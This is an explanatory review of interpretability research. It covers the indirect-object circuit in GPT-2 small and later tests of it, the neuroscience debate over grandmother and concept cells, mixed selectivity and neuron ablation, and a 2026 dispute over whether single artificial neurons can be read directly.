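### The indirect-object circuit

The popular task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to". The right answer is "Anna", the indirect object. The model scores every possible next word, and the team measured success as the right name's score minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, this gap averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

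GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position in the text to another's. The team traced the circuit backwards from the answer. They patched in one head's output from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only one chosen part of the model. If the gap shrank, that connection mattered. They found three main steps:

1. At the second "Tom", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "Tom" and record where it was. Induction heads provide similar information by a different route.
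2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this record and turn the next group of heads away from "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads look back at the names, mostly attend to "Anna", and copy it to the output.

The model finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the remaining name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including backup heads that copy that name if researchers remove the usual name movers.

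With all the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the gap. The team then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, as a harder test of whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the team removed either random sets or whole groups of heads. But a deliberate search found sets whose removal made them differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. So the circuit leaves out parts that the model can use for the task. The team also did not explain the layers of artificial neurons between the attention layers, which the model needed for the task.

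The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting repeated names, repeating the right name, "Anna", should make it choose the wrong one more often. When the team added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the wrong name. The team concedes that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

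Wang and colleagues defend their narrow focus by comparing it to the use of model organisms. The circuit has since become so well known that GPT-5 can describe it from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives an example, in which GPT-5 wrongly credits the circuit to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may therefore only be reproducing what it memorized.

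### The same model with other prompts

If the model simply discarded repeated names, it would have no name left when both occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried such sentences and found that GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time. The circuit on its own did even better than the full model:

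| Mentions of the right name | Gap in the full model | Gap in the circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

A circuit that explains the model should not outperform it by this much. Nainani and colleagues traced the gap to how researchers test a circuit, by ablating every connection outside it. In the original sentences only "Tom" occurs twice, so the circuit includes only the connections that carry information from the second "Tom" to the duplicate-token heads. In the new sentences, the full model also detects that "Anna" occurs twice, and one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the two names. The ablation removes the information about "Anna", so the isolated circuit always suppresses "Tom" and gets the right answer.

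When the team searched for circuits again using the new sentences, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections overlapping. They see this as evidence that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The overlap is good evidence that the model reuses the heads, but the simple account of what the heads compute did not hold for the new sentences.

The mechanism may vary even within the original task. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended strongly on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they depended more on small changes of wording. The same attention heads often took part across prompts but received different signals. A circuit for a whole task may therefore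 merge several mechanisms, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also argues. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) raises the question of whether circuits also reproduce a model's errors.

### Other models and other stages of training

The best evidence that findings from one model transfer to others comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for the indirect-object circuit in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training.

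Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after the model had trained on about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and stopped being one at about 30 billion, while other heads took over that function. But the steps in the circuit stayed much the same. The team measured the share of the effect at each step that passed through the expected kind of head. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, with no sudden shifts once the circuit had formed.

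The details varied between models. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though larger Pythia models did. Heads that reduce the score of repeated words hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia. Because the team knew which kinds of head to look for, the familiar steps were easier to find than a different method would have been. They warn that their tasks were simple and that harder ones may allow more varied solutions.

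Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compared three small networks that had learned the same artificial sequences from different random starting weights. Each relied on just three of the 64 dimensions in its activations. Removing those three reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only those three preserved it. The dimensions pointed in almost unrelated directions across the networks, but after alignment the information in them had a correlation of about 0.99. A researcher who compared only the directions would conclude that the networks had learned different things, when they had learned nearly the same thing in different coordinates.

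Schiffman also reports compact subspaces for the indirect-object task in six language models, from GPT-2 small to one with 32 billion parameters. This suggests that the models share something in how they do the task, though at a more abstract level than a list of attention heads.

### Different parts list, same computation

Researchers can even get different circuits from one model doing one task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic circuit-finding method on five Pythia models, using a task in which the model must copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They used five sets of words, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed. They ran the method three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

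In the largest model, two circuits for the same set of words shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, barely more than the 36.6% shared by circuits for different sets. The differences between the circuits for rare and common words therefore may not mean that the model handles those words differently. The team then took the connections common to all the sets and added those found for only one set. The added connections improved accuracy on the other sets by 81–97% as much as on their own set. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

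To check that their method could detect a real difference, the team trained toy models that used separate components for two rules, and the method found the difference. This is a good use of toy models for testing a tool, since the researchers knew the right answer. Their result does not contradict that of Franco and colleagues, who changed the form of the prompt and not just how common the words were. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one kind of prompt also works on another. Without that test, finding different circuits does not show that the model is doing different computations.

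SAEs have a similar problem, since their features often depend on their random starting weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only these weights. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

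The unstable features differed from one SAE to the next, but together they occupied much the same subspace. Different sets of axes can describe the same space, just as a map can give every position in terms of north and east or in terms of north-east and north-west. In a space with many dimensions, two such sets may have no closely matching axes, and the SAE's random initialization can determine which set it learns. However, some overlap is unsurprising because, by one measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions.

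Stability also distinguished the trained network from a random one, which interpretability scores did not. Few features were stable when the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. But the main experiment used the same trained model for all 96 SAEs, so a feature's stability across them does not show that another model would have it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing which aspects of an explanation stay the same when the random initialization, model or conditions change. On present evidence, the main steps of a computation and the subspaces it uses recur more reliably than particular attention heads, connections or SAE features.

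### Parts left over from training

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard University, has a different objection to studying a single finished model. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she argues that some of a model's parts may be vestigial, having developed early in training and no longer mattering. Researchers who see only the finished model may invent a function for these parts.

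Her example is the image classifier, in which some artificial neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these seemingly essential neurons from forming during training, the network performed better. This shows that a network can learn another solution when trained without such neurons from the start, but a network that already has them may still use them.

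Saphra argues that editing a finished model to see what changes can mislead researchers about what a neuron does. A neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the model, so that switching it off damages the model's French even if producing French is not the neuron's function. She recommends checking whether a structure and its supposed function appear together during training. In one kind of language model, an internal structure formed just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar. The timing is useful evidence that the structure contributed to the improvement, but a third change could have caused both.

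Tigges and colleagues made this check, though not in reply to Saphra. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the indirect-object task, which supports the function Wang and colleagues gave them. The circuit's later stability also suggests that a snapshot can be informative. Researchers who examined Pythia-160M at 20 billion tokens and again at 40 billion would have found different sets of name-mover heads, but they would probably have described the same steps.

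## Naming a cell by what excites it

Researchers call an artificial neuron a cat neuron when pictures of cats excite it more than anything else they have tried. Neuroscientists have long named brain cells in the same way. Such a name describes the pictures that excited the cell, but people easily assume that it also describes the cell's job, and then that the brain stores its knowledge of cats in that cell. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about whether single cells store knowledge in this way, mostly using the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

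### Gnostic units and grandmother cells

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that single brain cells stand for whole familiar things, such as a face, a hand or a place. He called them gnostic units, after the Greek word for knowledge. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, traces the idea to three sets of findings. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recorded cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles, and cells at later stages of processing that respond only to more specific shapes. Konorski extended this series to cells for each familiar thing. Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain, had trouble telling objects apart by sight. Some people with brain injuries could no longer recognise one kind of thing, such as faces.

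Nobody had yet recorded such a cell in a mammal. Konorski also predicted that cells for faces, cells for places and so on would occupy separate areas of cortex, and Gross notes that later research confirmed many of these areas. Finding these areas does not show that each cell inside them stands for one thing.

Jerome Lettvin, who taught at MIT and did not know of Konorski's proposal, invented the grandmother cell as a joke around 1969. He told his students about a neurosurgeon who finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in person, upside down or in a caricature. The surgeon destroys these cells in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but cannot remember his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

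Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) presented a serious version of the idea, a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. In 1890 William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches, and in 1940 Charles Sherrington had proposed "a million-fold democracy" of cells instead. Barlow took a position between them. He thought that one cell could not represent everything in a percept, but that a small number of cells do so together. He called them "cardinal" cells because the church has many cardinals but only one pope.

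### Hand and face cells

Meanwhile Charles Gross and his colleagues, also at MIT, were recording from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. In a 1972 paper they described a cell that did not respond to any of their usual lights and shapes. It fired strongly when they waved a hand in front of the screen. They spent the next 12 hours trying paper cut-outs, and found that the ones that excited it most looked to them like the shadow of a monkey's hand. They also found cells that responded most strongly to faces.

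Konorski took these cells as confirmation of his theory of gnostic units. Gross later wrote that his group's familiarity with gnostic units had probably primed them to notice such cells. From the 1980s onwards, other laboratories repeated and extended the findings, but the cells do not fit the theory well. Even the most selective face cells usually respond, more weakly, to several other faces, and different cells respond to different aspects of a face, as one would expect if a group of cells identifies a face jointly. Researchers also found little evidence of cells for fruit or branches, which matter to monkeys too. Gross suggests that monkeys have more specialised cells for faces because they must tell so many similar faces apart.

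### Five claims under one name

Much of the later argument mixed up claims of very different strength. They are easiest to keep apart in a table:

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Selectivity | The cell responds to few of the things that researchers show. |
| Invariance | It responds to a thing in many forms, such as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. |
| Sparse coding | Few cells respond to each thing, but each cell responds to several things. |
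| Localist coding | The cell stands for one familiar thing, even if similar things excite it weakly. |
| Strict grandmother cell | The cell, or a set of interchangeable copies, responds to one thing only. The brain needs these cells to recognise that thing, and their firing is enough. |

Hardly anyone proposed a single irreplaceable cell; Lettvin's version had 18,000. With many copies, a person could lose a few and still recognise their grandmother.

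Recording from a cell can show selectivity and invariance, but not that the brain needs the cell for recognition or that the cell's firing is enough to produce it. Testing either claim means silencing the cells, as the surgeon in Lettvin's story did, or exciting them artificially.

### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The most striking recordings came from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in these patients' brains to find where their seizures start, and researchers can use the same electrodes to record single cells. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used this method in eight patients to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

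The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. For each picture that excited a cell, they later showed three to eight different views of the same person or thing. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time.

Over 21 sessions, the team recorded 993 units: 343 single cells and 650 small clusters of cells whose signals they could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and those responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures. Of the 132, 51 responded to a particular person or thing across different views: 38 to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food. Twenty-one of the 51 were clusters rather than single cells.

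One unit fired at all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and hardly at all at the other 80, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs and a drawing of Halle Berry, to Berry dressed as Catwoman and to her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. A third responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought both buildings were the Opera House, so the unit's activity matched the patient's belief better than it matched the building in the picture.

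Quian Quiroga and colleagues argued in the same paper against reading these cells as grandmother cells, though newspapers and magazines soon made the connection. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. The team had time to show only a tiny fraction of what the patients knew, so if each cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very lucky to find it within half an hour.

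### What a hundred pictures can show

Suppose a person knows 20,000 people, places and things, and one of their brain cells responds to 100 of them, or 0.5%. A researcher shows the person pictures of 100 of the 20,000, chosen at random. The chance that the cell responds to none of the pictures is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The chance that it responds to exactly one is 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹, or about 30%, which leaves about 9% for two or more.

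The researcher ignores the silent cells because they give nothing to report. Of the cells that respond, about 77% (0.30 / 0.39) respond to exactly one picture. Each of these cells would look like a cell for one person, although it also responds to about 99 other things that the researcher never showed.

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) reasoned in the opposite direction, using the recordings to estimate the share of things that excite a typical cell. If a cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures, and every possible share *a* was equally likely beforehand, the probability of each value of *a* is proportional to a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s). For a cell that responds to one of 100 pictures, the most probable share is 1%, or 200 of 20,000 things. The team extended the method to whole sessions, so that silent units counted too, and applied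 it to 1,425 units from 11 patients.

Their main estimate was 0.54%, and they thought the true value probably lay between 0.2% and 1%. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, a typical cell responds to about 50–150 of them. The region has roughly a billion cells, so about five million respond to each thing. A 2008 paper by Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried states its conclusion in its title, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*.

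The same figures can be used to test the strict theory. Suppose each cell responded to only one of 20,000 things, with the cells divided evenly among them. A typical session had 42 units and 88 pictures, so the expected number of responsive units would be 42 × 88 / 20,000, or about 0.18. Waydo and colleagues found an average of 7.9. For the theory to hold, the things in the pictures would need about 40 times their even share of cells. That is a large excess, even though some is likely because the researchers chose people and places that the patients knew well.

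The estimate of 0.54% is less certain than the case against strict grandmother cells. It assumes that all cells are equally selective, which predicts 15.9 responsive units in a typical session, twice as many as the team found. The number of pictures that excited at least one unit was close to the prediction, at 16.4 against a predicted 17.9. The responses therefore came from fewer cells than predicted, and the estimate is probably an average over some cells that respond to many things and others that respond to very few. The electrodes also missed cells that stayed silent throughout, and including them would lower the figure. Waydo and colleagues mention another possibility, that the cells signal how recent or familiar something is. A cell might then respond to only one or a few of several hundred things that the memory system is currently tracking.

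### Responding to a thing and coding for it

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended localist coding in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He argued mainly that a cell can respond to several things and still code for only one. In a well-known computer model of reading, for example, each word has its own unit. The word "blur" slightly excites the unit for "blue" because the words share letters, but that unit still stands for "blue".

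Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that Bowers had confused the activity a word causes with the place where the model stores its knowledge of the word. Deleting the unit for "time" in the reading model makes it unable to recognise "time", so the model does store that knowledge in one place. But recordings of brain cells show only activity, and both kinds of theory predict that a thing will excite several cells and that a cell will respond to several things. They also raised the sampling problem, citing a study of monkeys in which a single cell out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. The cell might have responded to other faces if the experimenters had shown them.

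Plaut and McClelland also showed that Bowers was wrong to suggest that the 50–150 things in Waydo and colleagues' estimate might all be views of one person. If a cell responded to only one thing, and that thing made up at least 0.2% of everything the patient knows, the patient would know at most 500 things, which is far too few.

Their deeper objection was that nobody can say what counts as "one thing". A person's grandmother does, but it is unclear whether a tulip in a vase does, or the piece of toast that Bowers ate on a certain morning. He recognised it as toast although he had never seen that piece before. If the brain has one cell for toast in general, that cell's activity doesn't distinguish burnt toast from buttered. If it has a separate cell for each piece, recognising a new piece depends on many cells at once, and the code is no longer localist.

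Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, answers that the grandmother cell theory has always been limited to familiar categories. McClelland needs only a general tulip cell unless he can recognise that particular tulip, and other active cells may account for the details he sees. For the same reason, Bowers does not accept that a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao refutes the theory. They found that about 200 cells in a monkey's brain jointly represent human faces as points in a space of 50 dimensions. Bowers replies that the monkeys did not know these people, so the theory does not predict a cell for each of them.

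Bowers is right about that experiment, but his distinction between responding and coding creates a need for further evidence. If a cell responds to two people but, under the theory, may code for only one of them, something other than its responses has to show which one. In the reading model, that evidence comes from deleting a unit. Nobody has done the equivalent in a brain for a single familiar person.

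Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing*, found no reported case of someone losing the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object. They take this as evidence that such cells, if they exist, do little. The evidence is weak, because to cause such a loss an injury would have to destroy one scattered set of cells and spare their neighbours. Quian Quiroga and colleagues make a stronger point in their own paper, that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. So people probably don't need the Aniston cell to see who is in a photograph.

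### Whether the idea failed

Most researchers now call the cells in the medial temporal lobe concept cells and connect them with memory. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) describes several findings that a simple chain from lines to shapes to people would not predict. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. When researchers showed patients a picture that blended Bill Clinton with George Bush, the cells' activity matched the man the patient reported seeing. And when patients repeatedly saw two unrelated things close together in time, cells could come to link them. These findings suggest that the cells learn associations, which visual similarity alone does not explain.

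The newest recordings add detail but do not settle what the cells stand for. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, report that responses in this region do not vary with context. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, a November 2026 study, identified 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. The researchers reserved the term "concept cell" for the 86 of these that also responded to the matching written name. They point out that any of the silent units might have qualified if the experiment had included the right concept. By the same reasoning, some of the 86 might not have qualified if it had included more concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, contrast these cells with the more distributed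 representations in the neocortex, where Konorski had placed his gnostic units.

Barwich writes that neuroscientists have "not disproved but mainly forgotten" the grandmother cell. She still counts it as a failure, because it never became precise enough to explain anything. Researchers did not agree on whether such a cell would respond to *my* grandmother or to *a* grandmother, or whether it would respond to her voice and perfume as well as her face. Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, disputes that the idea has failed.

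The evidence is against the strict version, even in the medial temporal lobe, where it looked most plausible. Cells there respond to more than one thing, and far too many of them respond to any given picture. The localist version is still open, partly because its defenders and critics disagree about what would count against it. Most researchers now record many cells at once and ask what they represent together.

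### Bar detectors that measured curvature

A cell's name can be wrong even when researchers have described its responses correctly. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski showed this in *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988). They trained a small artificial neural network to work out how a surface curves from the way light and shadow fall on it. Then they tested the neurons in its middle layer with bars of light, as Hubel and Wiesel had tested cells in the cortex. They responded best to bars at particular angles, much like the real cells.

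Lehky and Sejnowski trained a neural network to measure the curvature of smoothly shaded surfaces. Some of its artificial neurons helped it find the direction of the curve, and others helped it tell a bulge from a hollow. A physiologist who recorded from these neurons would have called them bar or edge detectors. To find their roles, Lehky and Sejnowski had to look at where each neuron sent its output, which they called its projective field, as well as at what excited it.

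The experiment shows that a bar detector and a curvature detector can give the same recordings. The responses of the brain's line-preferring cells to bars therefore cannot rule out that these cells measure curvature, though the experiment does not show that they do.

### Cells with mixed preferences

Many cells have no single preference to name. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order and then do one of two memory tasks. Many cells responded to particular combinations of object and task. An invented example with two objects shows why this matters:

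| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition task | 10 pulses | 0 pulses |
| Recall task | 0 pulses | 10 pulses |

This cell averages 5 pulses for each object and 5 for each task. A researcher who tested one property at a time would find no preference and might ignore the cell. But if the researcher knew from other cells that the monkey saw object A, they could tell from this cell's pulses which task the monkey was doing.

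As Hu and colleagues note, information about the task could still be read from the population's activity without the individually selective cells. Rigotti and colleagues also found that the activity had fewer independent patterns when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests but does not prove that mixed responses are useful. Neuroscientists had often recorded cells with mixed responses and found them confusing, and a search for the most selective cells would leave them out.

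A list of what excites a cell can also leave out what suppresses it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that neurons in the visual cortex have both a preferred feature, which raises their activity, and an "anti-preferred" feature, which lowers it. Both features are needed to drive these neurons across their full range of firing.

### The same step in artificial networks

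*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists grandmother neurons and mixed selectivity among the problems that neuroscience and interpretability share, and pairs mixed selectivity with polysemantic neurons.

The nearest thing to an Aniston cell in a network came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues described an artificial neuron that responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the written word "spider", and compared it to the Halle Berry cell. They could also look at images from the whole range of a neuron's activity, which no one can do with a patient. The neuron that responded most strongly to Donald Trump also responded, more weakly, to associates such as Mike Pence.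 These findings are good evidence of selectivity, invariance and the same kind of association that researchers found in people, but not that CLIP recognises Trump through that neuron alone.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a sampling problem in BERT, a language model from Google. They collected the sentences that most excited an artificial neuron and looked for what the sentences had in common. The neuron often seemed to have a clear, simple meaning within one collection of text, but a different meaning in another. Each collection covers only a narrow part of English, so its top sentences can share a theme that has little to do with the neuron's full behaviour. More sentences from the same collection would only have made the wrong meaning look better supported. The same thing happened with directions that combine several neurons,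 so studying those instead of single neurons does not avoid the problem.

You can name a neuron accurately and still know little about how much it matters. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues measured the selectivity of each unit in image classifiers by taking its average activation for the class that excited it most, subtracting its average for all other classes, and dividing by the sum of the two. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. When they ablated units one at a time, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing units with low selectivity.

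*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews this and later work. One well-known artificial neuron, in a network trained to predict text, tracks whether a review is positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated this "sentiment neuron", the network still detected sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos note that ablation is limited here because other units may carry the same information and the network was trained with the unit present. In a separate study, they therefore discouraged selectivity during training, as in Saphra's example of the cat neurons, and found that the networks largely did not need it.

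The evidence is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos also cite Dalvi and colleagues, who found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. Another team, which ablated many units together, found selectivity mildly helpful. Hu and colleagues mention work by Bau and colleagues, who changed a model's behaviour by manipulating units with clear meanings. Selectivity is therefore a poor guide to importance, but a selective unit may still be important, so researchers have to test each one.

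### Five colour neurons

Some researchers were returning to single neurons in late 2026. *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, a study at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, examined whether anyone can rigorously understand even one. It required an interpretation to be complete, falsifiable and relevant at the same time, and applied these criteria to artificial neurons that respond selectively to colour. Researchers had reported such neurons for years without testing them against all three criteria.

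The study combined ablation with artificial test images, natural photographs and direct changes to the input. Five neurons across three image models (ResNet50 and the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32) passed these tests. Some responded to one range of colours and some to two, and some became less active when their colour appeared. A researcher who looked only at the images that excited a neuron most would probably misname the neurons that became less active.

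Colour is a favourable case because researchers can make test images that cover its whole range. A neuron for a person or an idea would be much harder to test, because nobody can list everything that might excite it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues, for example, could show only a tiny part of what their patients knew. The five neurons show that an interpretation of a single unit can survive several demanding tests, but not how many other units have interpretations that would.

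## The 2026 dispute over reading single artificial neurons

Around 2020 many interpretability researchers decided they could not understand a neural network by studying its neurons one at a time, because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. They spent the next few years building tools to separate these mixed responses. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped produce the original evidence, published an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread it. He now thinks researchers can read most neurons directly.

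If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers missed real structure, much like the microscopists who dismissed the Golgi apparatus as an effect of staining. Anatomists who drew the rete mirabile in people made the opposite mistake, believing in a structure that humans do not have.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The best-known evidence was the neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard interpretation. As far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no underlying feature, and the neuron just happened to respond to two unrelated features.

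The other main piece of evidence was the car detector whose signal spread in the next layer across neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Olah, Cammarata and their co-authors explained this by superposition. On their account, the network had stored the car as a combination of dog neurons, and later neurons could recover the car from that combination. A network could combine its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which features shared a neuron would reveal very little.

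Two measurements from 2023 made the position look worse. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project he had started at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons and trained SAEs to extract cleaner features.

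The argument had a gap even then, because superposition is only one cause of polysemantic neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. The simplest is that features may not align with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents one feature with the direction (0.7, 0.7) and another with (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons take part in both features, so both look polysemantic. But the layer has only as many features as neurons, and the two directions are at right angles, so the features are not in superposition.

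### The cat-and-car neuron revisited

Cammarata now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Gao (2026), in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!"), a Chinese report on the essay, describes how he reached this view. Feature visualisation searches for an image that excites a neuron, and the search tends to take the easiest route. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the search often added whiskers or fur whether or not they were needed to excite the neuron. Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that the search had to follow the path along which real photographs excite the neuron. They also looked for the images that suppress it most.

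Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat excited the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. The contrast between pointed and round had gone unnoticed because a list of only the images that most excited the neuron could not reveal the ones that suppressed it.

The dog neurons have a similar explanation. According to Gao, the team traced signals through the circuit, ablated parts of it, and concluded that these neurons detect an object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs in photographs often fit this description, and so do cars seen from the front. The car signal gains the information that the object faces forward, then continues to the neurons that identify cars. Feature visualisation had produced images of dogs because the training set contained far more dogs than cars.

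Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads the car from the supposed hiding place. The circuit he and Olah published is the only one of this kind he has ever seen, and as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

The 2020 claims do badly on the four questions about premature confidence. The researchers saw pictures of cats and cars for one neuron and claimed that it responded to two unrelated features, but a neuron that responded to a shape cats and cars share would have produced the same pictures. To tell which explanation was right, they needed to test the neuron on images of the shape without the animal or the vehicle. They already knew how to do this, since they had tested curve detectors with artificial images. For the dog circuit, they needed to show that a later neuron used the hidden signal. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative at the time, and the overconfidence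 came later, as other researchers built on two striking examples.

The V-shape account needs the same kind of test, because a neuron could respond to V shapes and, separately, to something else about cats. The most useful images would be cat faces with the pointed outline rounded off, and V shapes that don't look like cats. If the rounded cat faces still excited the neuron more than other round objects did, "V detector" would be another incomplete name.

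Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. In the original, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that engineers had later introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new versions, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

This is good evidence that the muddle in InceptionV1 was not inevitable for a network of that size. It does not show that the original was clean, because the retrained network has different neurons. Cammarata accepts that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers, and blames a design fault that weak tools made look worse. The 2020 researchers were therefore right that their network's late layers were hard to read, but they were wrong about the reason and wrong to treat one old network as typical.

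### Recursive generalization

Cammarata still has to explain neurons that respond to several things. He proposes that a neuron starts with one meaning and adds related ones, each of which can lead to more, and he calls this recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step was small.

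If superposition is right, a network that runs short of neurons should start to combine unrelated features in the same neurons. Cammarata instead expects recursive generalization, in which each neuron covers a broader category, such as all cars rather than one kind of car. He trained his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found it legible at every size.

Gao describes a harsher version, in which he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One of them, which detected curves and rings, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

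This result counts against the idea that crowding always produces arbitrary mixtures, but an early layer of an image model is a weak test of that idea. Olah and colleagues expected features to overlap when they rarely occur together, and curves at different angles occur together in most photographs. An image classifier can also recognise a bicycle without representing a curve's exact angle, so merging curve detectors may do little harm, whereas a language model that merged two people's birthdays would get one of them wrong.

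The essay's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can output positive or negative numbers, so Cammarata counts its two sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand about 2–4%.

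Cammarata attaches many caveats to these numbers. They depend on how weak an activation the researcher includes and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats. The auditing tool also made mistakes. It used only earlier text, so it assigned some unrelated jobs to a neuron for the *Titanic*. In those cases, the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata says he included a score mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

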